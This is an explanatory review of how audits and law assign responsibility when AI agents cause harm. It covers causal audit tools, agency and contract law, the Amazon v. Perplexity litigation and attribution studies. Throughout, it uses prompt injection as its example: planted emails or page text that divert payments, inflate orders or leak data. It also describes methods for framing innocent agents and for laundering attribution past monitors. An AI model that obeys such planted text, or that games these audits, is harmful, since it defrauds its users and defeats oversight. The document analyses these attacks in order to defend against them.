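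An audit sorts messages into those that pass every check, those that fail one, and those that are missing although another message or a receipt refers to them. A message that fails a check counts against nobody. When a message is missing, the audit gives a party's degree of responsibility as a range. In case C, if either the user's order or the supplier's email was enough, the order has degree 1/2. If someone deletes the email from the record, Audita reports a degree between 1/2 and 1, because the order may have been the only request. In 450 tests with deleted messages, the range always contained the true value.

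Du and Chen treat a citation as the agent's admission that it acted because of the cited message. If a payment cited only the user's order, the email would count as an unused backup, but if it cited both, they could be joint causes. However, a citation written by a language model is just another stated reason, which is weak evidence of what the model acted on. For language models, the safer rule is to keep agents' explanations in the record but draw no causal links from them, as in HANSARD, the audit architecture proposed by Sardianos and colleagues.

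Audita's later steps can correct some bad citations. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, grades the rest under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, and then reruns the events without each proposed cause. It reports a cause only if removing it lowers the risk of the outcome by a margin declared in advance. Suppose an agent receives two requests to pay, either of which would be enough, but cites only the user's order. The agent still pays when Audita removes that order, so Audita doesn't report the order as a cause on its own.

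The opposite error could go undetected. Suppose the agent obeys only its user but also cites the email, and Audita's model treats the user's request and the email as a joint cause. Removing both stops the payment, so the rerun appears to confirm the joint cause, and the email gets a degree of 1/2 although it made no difference. An auditor can catch this by also running the agent with each request alone.

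The reruns are exact only if the auditor can reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. Otherwise Audita compares frequencies under a strict statistical rule. With 100 reruns of each version and 95% confidence, the observed fall in risk has to exceed the declared margin by about 30 percentage points, so Audita would often fail to report an email that made a wrong payment only slightly more likely.

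### Omissions as causes

The loss in case D may also depend on something that nobody did, such as asking the user to confirm a new account number. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, discuss a homeowner who goes away in hot weather and whose flowers die because her neighbour doesn't water them. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool, or if that neighbour or any other had watered them, but few people would say that every neighbour caused the flowers to die.

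Some philosophers conclude that only the weather is a cause, others count every omission as a cause, and a third group gives omissions a secondary status. Sarah McGrath argues that whether the neighbour's omission is a cause depends on whether she was supposed to water the flowers, for example because she had promised to. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a ranking of situations by normality can reproduce any of these views. If not acting is always more normal than acting, omissions are never causes. If a promise makes watering the normal thing to do, the omission of the neighbour who promised is a cause and the other neighbours' omissions are not.

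Audita in effect adopts McGrath's view. It gives an omission its own variable only if a registered duty required someone to act. If the firm's payment software had a registered duty to ask about new account numbers, its failure to ask is a cause of the loss in case D, alongside the user's request and the email. If the duty is unregistered, the model leaves out the omission, and the audit can't count it as a cause. A provider therefore has a reason not to register a duty to supply a safeguard that is missing.

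Du and Chen tested omissions with 74 simulated accidents in which a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt. Every command issued complied with the rules. Audita blamed only the party that should have ordered the halt. Language models acting as judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs, unless the list of suspects included the party that had stayed silent.

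### Separating cause from fault

Audita reports its findings under four headings from negligence law: which duties applied to a party, whether the party breached them, whether the party caused the outcome, and how much harm resulted. It can therefore report that a party broke a rule without changing the outcome, or caused a loss without breaking any rule.

It also labels a party a conduit if that party only passed on what it received. In one of Du and Chen's test cases, the second party in a chain of four introduces an error, and the third and fourth relay it unchanged. All four have degree of responsibility 1, since any of them could have broken the chain. The breach belongs to the second party, and the third and fourth are conduits.

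Suppose that in case D a mail agent reads the email and passes the false account number to a payment agent. The firm has registered one duty for each party:

| Party | Registered duty | Degree of responsibility | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Order only payments that the firm owes | 1 | A cause, without a breach |
| Mail agent | Pass on account numbers exactly as written | 1 | A cause and a conduit, without a breach |
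| Payment agent | Pay only accounts in the firm's supplier record | 1 | A cause, in breach |

Being a conduit doesn't excuse a party that should have checked what it passed on. If the mail agent had a duty to compare new account numbers with the supplier record and didn't, it would be in breach even though it copied the number correctly.

The table omits the thief because Audita grades only parties that sign their messages, and a stranger's email has no such signature. The mail agent's log could preserve the email's text, but it wouldn't identify the author. This is a serious gap for indirect prompt injection.

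### Making an innocent party a cause

Audita separates cause from fault mainly because other people can make an innocent party a true cause of harm. Du and Chen describe two ways someone could do this without forging anything.

In the simpler one, a dishonest agent waits for the victim to send an ordinary, permitted message, then does something harmful and cites that message. The agent would have behaved properly if the victim had sent nothing, so the victim's message is a but-for cause of the harm. Every signature is valid, and an honest rerun confirms the finding.

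The other method is to remove a backup cause. In a simulated warehouse, the victim sends a vehicle along a corridor, as the rules allow, and a third party's speeding leads to a collision there. The attacker was supposed to send a second vehicle, and a collision would then have happened whatever the victim did. By holding that vehicle back, the attacker makes the collision depend on the victim's vehicle. The attacker's own decision is not a cause of the collision, since sending the second vehicle would not have prevented it.

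Across 600 simulated incidents, these methods raised the victim's degree of responsibility to 1 every time. Audita never found the victim at fault, because a finding of fault also requires the party's own breach. It judges breach only from the party's own messages and omissions and the messages the party had received. Other people can change what a party causes, but they can't turn conduct that followed the rules into a breach. Du and Chen admit that this guarantee follows from their definitions, but it is still useful because their attacks show that no causal score could provide the same protection by itself.

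Audita can also trace the manipulation. It compares the attacker's conduct with a policy declared for the attacker and checks whether following that policy would have kept the victim from becoming decisive. In 330 further tests, the attacker tried to shift suspicion onto someone who had departed from their plan for a good reason. Audita identified the attacker every time and never found the other party at fault.

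The user in case D is in much the same position as the victim of the simpler method. The user's ordinary request is a but-for cause of the loss, and a replay will confirm it. The provider can truthfully say that the user's instruction set the transfer in motion, but the thief planned for that, and it is no evidence of fault. To establish fault, the provider would have to show that the user broke a duty, for example by ignoring an agreement to confirm changes to suppliers' accounts by phone.

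The finding of fault then depends heavily on who wrote the duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. A provider could register a duty for users to verify every account number themselves, which would put nearly every victim of this kind of theft in breach. Audita requires the standard to be declared but can't determine whether it is reasonable.

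The separation also leaves no one at fault for some harmful errors. An agent may fulfill all its duties, reason consistently and still reach a wrong answer that causes a loss. Du and Chen prove that when such errors are possible, no standard based only on the record can both clear everyone who complied and find at fault everyone whose wrong output caused harm. A standard that did both would in effect check whether the answer was right.

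### What the experiments covered

Du and Chen's main experiment used a group of language models that solved school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers introduced faults and measured the total difference between each method's degrees of responsibility and the correct ones:

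| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to them | 0.159 |

In 95–98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a method that names one culprit was bound to do badly. In a separate test of 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody. The language models named someone in every run, even though their instructions allowed the answer "none".

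These results mostly show that the software computes what its designers intended. The designers calculated the correct degrees of responsibility from the same kind of definition that Audita uses, including its treatment of duties. A method that defines responsibility differently would therefore lose points even if its definition were better. With the smallest model, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita (0.041 against 0.111). On Who&When, whose logs can't be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41–51% for the language models.

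The guarantees also rest on three assumptions, each of which could fail for a firm that uses a payment agent:

- **The auditor can rerun the system exactly.** This is unlikely if the model runs on a provider's servers.
- **All influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita still did not over-blame anyone.
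- **Nobody steals a signing key.** A thief with the user's key could issue orders that Audita would attribute to the user.

Nobody has yet tested Audita on real machines or on a business's live systems. The calculation also slows down quickly as the number of interacting candidates grows, taking under a second for eight and about a minute for 14.

### An act spread over many agents

Audita grades each party's commands individually, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because a group can behave in ways that none of its members does alone. An attacker can exploit this through attribution laundering, which Sardianos and colleagues warn about and which leaves no single agent decisive.

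HANSARD includes a number meant to expose this. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when we remove every agent in the set S and let the others carry on. The synergy residual compares the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of their separate effects:

residual = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent alone)) / v(all agents)

Suppose two agents each send an instruction that is enough on its own to trigger a payment. Removing either agent changes nothing, but removing both prevents the payment, so the residual is (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. If the payment needs both instructions, removing either agent prevents it, and so does removing both, so the residual is (1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −1.

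A residual near 1 indicates that the harm came from the combination of agents and that no single agent was decisive. The attacker's strategy therefore produces a positive finding, where a but-for test would produce none. With a hundred redundant agents, each agent's degree of responsibility falls to 1/100, but the residual is still 1.

However, the residual can miss laundering in a mixed system, a case that Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge nobody has studied. Suppose one agent makes all the firm's payments and will act on an instruction from either of two others. Removing the payment agent prevents the loss, but removing only one of the instructing agents does not.

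| Arrangement | Effect of removing each agent | Effect of removing all | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, either enough | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two agents, both needed | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One agent acts, the other is irrelevant | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One payment agent and two redundant instructing agents | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same residual, although only the last involves redundancy. Most firms would have a single agent or program that makes the payments, so an investigator should also calculate the residual for the instructing agents alone. In the last row, that residual is 1, which reveals the redundancy.

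A high residual does not prove bad intent either, because engineers often run several copies of an agent so that the system keeps working if one fails. HANSARD would also check for this kind of structure while the system runs, so that it could hold an action until a person approves it. Sardianos and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold would either flood people with requests or never trigger. They have not built HANSARD or tested any part of it, so nobody knows how often either would happen.

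### What an auditor could claim

HANSARD limits what an auditor may conclude from each kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one independent witness, with proof that no entry is altered or missing | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus reruns with stated uncertainty | A claim about causation |
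| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in other organisations | A claim that names a person or organisation |

HANSARD's witnesses are separate programs that record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory entry and delegation. They number their entries, so a deleted entry leaves a gap. They also label each piece of text with its source when it arrives, and the agent can't change the label. Unlike Audita, HANSARD is designed to use these labels to trace a stranger's email as a separate influence. It would still need other evidence, as Audita would, to identify the email's author.

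Audita permits stronger conclusions than HANSARD. It can report that the payment agent in case D caused the loss and breached its duty, and it can clear a party on the certified evidence if Audita's assumptions hold. When HANSARD finds no cause, it reports only that it found none within the limits of its search, which Sardianos and colleagues say never amounts to exoneration. They intend HANSARD to supply evidence and measurements but "never a verdict". Du and Chen also describe their findings as an input to legal judgment, not a ruling on liability.

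Audita and HANSARD could produce different findings about the payment agent even from the same events. Audita lets the operator, the vendors and an insurer jointly sign the record, which keeps any of them from rewriting it later. But their signatures on one account don't make it several independent observations, so under HANSARD's rules the auditor might still be unable to name the organisation behind the agent.

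In HANSARD, the arrangements made before an incident set the highest tier an investigation can reach. If a firm has only its provider's ordinary log and no sealed capture, its case stays at E0, where even a convincing replay of the theft counts only as a hypothesis.

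## When the law treats an agent's act as the principal's

A court can often decide who must bear a loss without finding out which instruction most influenced the agent. In case D, for example, the bank could rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most bank transfers between US businesses. Article 4A lets a firm and its bank agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat an order as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorized it. The firm can avoid this result by proving that nobody it had entrusted with payments, and nobody who got in through its own systems, caused the order. That will be hard when the firm's own agent sent the order using the firm's credentials.

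### Three ways to answer for someone else

Agency law developed for people who act through other people. US courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. It covers three main ways one person's act can bind another or make the other liable.

- **Actual authority.** An agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act. This includes steps that are necessary or incidental to the errand, so a bookkeeper told to pay an invoice may look up the account number without asking.
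- **Apparent authority.** The principal is also bound if the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a firm privately forbids its bookkeeper to order more than $1,000 of goods. It still owes for a $2,400 order if the supplier knew only that she did the firm's ordering.
- **Vicarious liability.** An employer must pay for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. The employer isn't liable when an employee goes off on an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all.

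None of these rules requires a court to find the strongest cause. If a human bookkeeper in case C knew of the user's order but paid only because the supplier's reminder annoyed her, she still had authority to pay.

In case D, the rules can favour the person who was deceived. If the forged email would have fooled a careful bookkeeper, she probably had actual authority to make the payment, because actual authority depends on what she reasonably believed the firm wanted. A technical permission check would still reject the payment if the email was not a permitted source. An email claiming that the user had approved the new account would not create apparent authority, because the claim came from the thief, not the firm.

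### Software as an instrument

These rules assume that the agent is a person. Under the Restatement, a program can't be an agent in the legal sense because it can't legally hold rights or owe obligations. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the Restatement's position that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a person whose program malfunctions unexpectedly is in the same position as if any other equipment they used had malfunctioned.

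The instrument view has different effects in contract and in tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. In contract, it tends to make it harder for the user to get out of a deal. A firm can sometimes avoid a deal by showing that an employee had neither actual nor apparent authority, but it can't easily argue that its own equipment lacked authority. In tort, the view can leave a victim with fewer ways to get compensation. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by an employee, and a program can't commit one, so the victim usually has to show that some person was careless or that a product was defective.

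In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and said the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

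Some scholars would keep more of agency law. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that courts could treat artificial agents as legal agents of their operators. An artificial agent's authority would then have limits, and its operator would not always be responsible for errors that the other party could have spotted. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are risky agents without intentions, so the law should judge their behaviour by objective standards and hold their designers and users responsible.

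Ayres and Balkin's approach suits vicarious liability better than the instrument view, because a court could ask whether the agent's conduct fell below the standard expected of a careful bookkeeper. Chopra and White's approach is harder to apply to a hijacked agent because actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and the earlier tests showed that an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what it acted on.

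### Contracts that no human reviewed

Legislators have written separate rules for contracts made by software. In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, approved the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as their own law. The General Assembly recommended it to all states that December, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide.

Article 7 of the UNCITRAL text deals with attribution in three steps:

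1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to deny attribution.

A country can also choose to adopt Article 8. It stops the other party from relying on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

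Suppose hidden text on a wholesaler's page makes a firm's agent order 500 toner cartridges instead of five. Article 7 attributes the order to the firm. If the wholesaler planted the text, Article 8 prevents it from enforcing the order, because it knew the firm did not expect such an order. If a prankster planted the text in a product review, the wholesaler can enforce the order unless the order's size should have made it suspicious. The text is equally a cause of the order in both cases, so any difference in outcome depends on what the wholesaler knew.

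Article 8 may also protect firms less as attacks become common. A wholesaler could argue that any firm using an agent in 2026 should reasonably expect it to sometimes follow planted instructions.

The Model Law also supports the kind of delegation in case E. Under Article 6, an action doesn't lose its legal effect just because the system used information from a source that changes over time, such as a list of payments. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't excuse a party from following the law.

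US law is older and leaves more questions unresolved. The E-SIGN Act of 2000, in title 15 of the U.S. Code (2010), protects contracts made by "electronic agents", but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so other law determines when an action is attributable.

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The uniform text attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool of whoever uses it. The Act also lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. A firm whose own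 agent made the mistake has no matching right under the Act and has to rely on the general law of mistake.

That law is hard to apply to software because it usually depends on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known, found no knowledge of a mistake, and upheld the trades. The programs were deterministic, so their behaviour followed from what the programmer wrote. The developer of a language model may have no particular belief about the order a given agent will place, so a court applying the same test could find that nobody had the relevant knowledge.

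Parties can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on a procedure in advance, as the first step of Article 7 allows. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft model terms for businesses. The European Law Institute had not adopted this May 2026 draft.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Contract rules connect a user to the other party in a deal. A separate question is whether an agent may enter a website with its user's permission if the site's owner objects. The leading US case is about Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in Assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user.

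Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the Assistant, and then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, in which a company that collected data from Facebook with Facebook users' consent also needed Facebook's permission. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

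According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, with Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy".

The Ninth Circuit chose a different analogy on August 4 and cancelled the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out how the court described the system:

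1. The browser on the user's own computer fetches the page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on what to do next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person". It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary users criminals.

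This is a clear case of attribution by rule. Perplexity's servers worked out each step on the page, so their instructions would pass a but-for test for most of what the Assistant did. But the court asked who "accesses" a computer under the statute, and a party can control many details of a visit without being the one who makes it.

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges wrote of "little to no existing caselaw" on ascribing responsibility for AI agents. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, and they noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for the users, whom Amazon might now sue instead.

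On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, relying more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Constantin also reports that Amazon had just blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Muse's users saw a message saying that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions they had agreed to. So for now, an agent like Comet's is unlikely to be hacking when it uses its user's login, but the user may be breaking a contract.

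### Whose errand was it?

Wu argues that the court's reasoning will not last, because it depends on where the software runs. Many newer agents browse from the provider's servers, and the judges left open whether a provider's control over such an agent could count as entering the website.

Wu proposes asking instead whose purposes the agent was serving. If the agent follows its user's directions, courts should presume that the provider has the user's permission to enter. The website could defeat the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own purposes, such as collecting data for another project. Wu compares this to the rule, dating from *Joel v. Morison* (1834), that limits an employer's liability when a servant leaves his errand for a "frolic" of his own.

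One advantage of the proposal is that moving an agent from a laptop to a data centre wouldn't change its legal position. Wu acknowledges a weakness, which is that the website's operator never sees the user's instruction, but replies that the operator can examine the requests the site receives and obtain the rest through disclosure of evidence in court.

The test is harder to apply to indirect prompt injection. Suppose planted text makes an agent open a user's order history and send it to a stranger. Opening the page doesn't follow the user's directions, so the presumption may never apply. But it doesn't serve the provider's purposes either, so Wu's exception doesn't cover it. A court would have to decide whether the agent opened the page because of the user or the planted text, and to do that it would need the kind of evidence a replay can provide.

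### Factual causes and duplicate causes in tort

Tort law, by contrast, always involves a causal question. A claimant normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the harm, and that the harm falls within the legal limits on liability.

The usual test for a factual cause is the but-for test, with an exception for duplicate causes. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway's engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fire would have done the same damage. Under the American Law Institute's later *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, each of two acts is a factual cause if either alone would have caused the harm at the same time. The NESS test gives the same result for two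 requests in case C that are each enough to cause the payment. The honest supplier still wouldn't owe anything for the duplicate payment, because sending a reminder breaks no duty.

A claimant who complains that someone failed to install a safeguard has to show that it would more likely than not have prevented the loss. In an invented example, emails like the one in case D succeed in 20% of runs without a check on new account numbers and in 3% of runs with one. If the check never makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, it would stop 17 out of every 20 attacks that now succeed, so there is an 85% chance that it would have stopped this one. If better training of the model would have reduced the rate only to 12%, then on the same assumption there is a 40% chance that it would have stopped this attack. The firm could then prove factual causation against whoever left out the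 check, but not against whoever trained the model.

### The thief's deliberate act

A factual cause may still be too remote for liability. Hart and Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed human act, meant to exploit a situation, usually breaks the causal chain to whoever created it. In their example, one person throws a lit cigarette into the bracken. As the flames are about to die out, a second person deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré attribute the fire to the second person.

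In case D, the thief corresponds to the person with the petrol. By this principle, the user's request and the missing safeguards only gave him an opportunity. The agent's decision to use the false number doesn't break the causal chain in the same way, because the agent isn't human and didn't know the number was false.

However, a person may have a duty not to give others an opportunity to do wrong. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. Hart and Honoré accept such results but classify them as liability for providing an opportunity, not for causing the harm. US law reaches a similar position through the scope of the risk. If the possibility of a crime is part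 of what made the conduct careless, the crime doesn't relieve the careless party of liability.

The table applies both ideas to case D. The developer is the company that made the model, and the deployer is the company that connected it to the firm's email and bank account and sold the result as a payment agent.

| Party | Factual cause of the diverted payment | Effect of the thief's deliberate act |
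|---|---|---|
| Injector | Yes, by substituting the account number | None, since the act was his own |
| User | Yes, by asking for the payment | Probably relieves the user, unless the user ignored a clear warning |
| Deployer | If a reasonable safeguard would probably have stopped the payment | Probably doesn't relieve the deployer, since such attacks are well known |
| Developer | If a reasonable improvement would probably have stopped it | Uncertain, since the deployer chose the tools and the developer may have warned about injection |

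Hart and Honoré's principle explains why nearly everyone would call the thief the cause, but the foreseeability rule is more useful to the firm because the thief may never be found. Under one Restatement rule, a victim can collect an intentional wrongdoer's share of the damages from a party that carelessly failed to guard against that specific wrong, though state laws differ.

Even if the firm proves causation, its negligence claim may fail because US courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties to a contract. Its claim against the deployer would therefore probably depend on their contract, which may cap the damages. The firm may have no claim against a developer it never dealt with.

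### Two statutes on harm from AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant therefore can't put the agent in the position of Hart and Honoré's second person, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. In case D, the deployer could blame the thief or the user, but not the agent's independence. The firm would still have to establish a duty and a breach, because the law does neither for it.

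The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The claimant has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. This presumption could matter a great deal for agents, since the logs the EU requires may not contain enough information to replay an agent's actions.

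The Directive wouldn't help the firm in case D, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. But if a planted instruction made a defective home assistant delete someone's family photographs, the manufacturer could be liable even though a stranger wrote the instruction. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs those claims.

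### How people assign causality to AI

Judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide which of several factual causes matters legally. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested that common sense with stories about an AI system that takes money by hacking bank accounts. Participants from the UK and the US rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the outcome, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

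In the first study, 50 people read that a user had told an AI to generate money and that the AI had chosen to do so by hacking. On average, they rated the AI's causality at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2. They thought the theft would have been more likely to happen without the user (38.3) than without the AI (16.1).

The second study varied who had made the decisions, with 52 to 56 people in each group:

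| Who decided | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The method affected participants' causal judgments much more than the goal did. When the AI had chosen to hack, whether the user had asked for money made little difference. The judgments also did not simply follow the but-for test. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user as far more causal than the AI, although their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly.

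A third study swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human carried it out. Participants consistently judged the human to be more causal, even when the human did exactly what the AI had done in the earlier version. Another experiment added the developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the theft, and lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. When the researchers divided the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants rated the agentic component as more causal.

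None of these stories contained a third party who planted instructions, so the results don't show how people would judge case D. Participants might attribute most of the causation to the thief, as Hart and Honoré would expect, and an agent that was deceived may seem less of a cause than one that chose to commit a crime. Participants also read short summaries with undisputed facts, unlike jurors, who hear evidence and legal instructions.

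Even so, the results suggest a difficulty for courts. People readily treat an AI as the main cause of a harm, but it has no money and can't be sued. A Californian jury that took this view would have to decide which people or companies to hold liable instead. The developer experiment suggests that a user who is sued alone has good reason to tell the jury about the developer.
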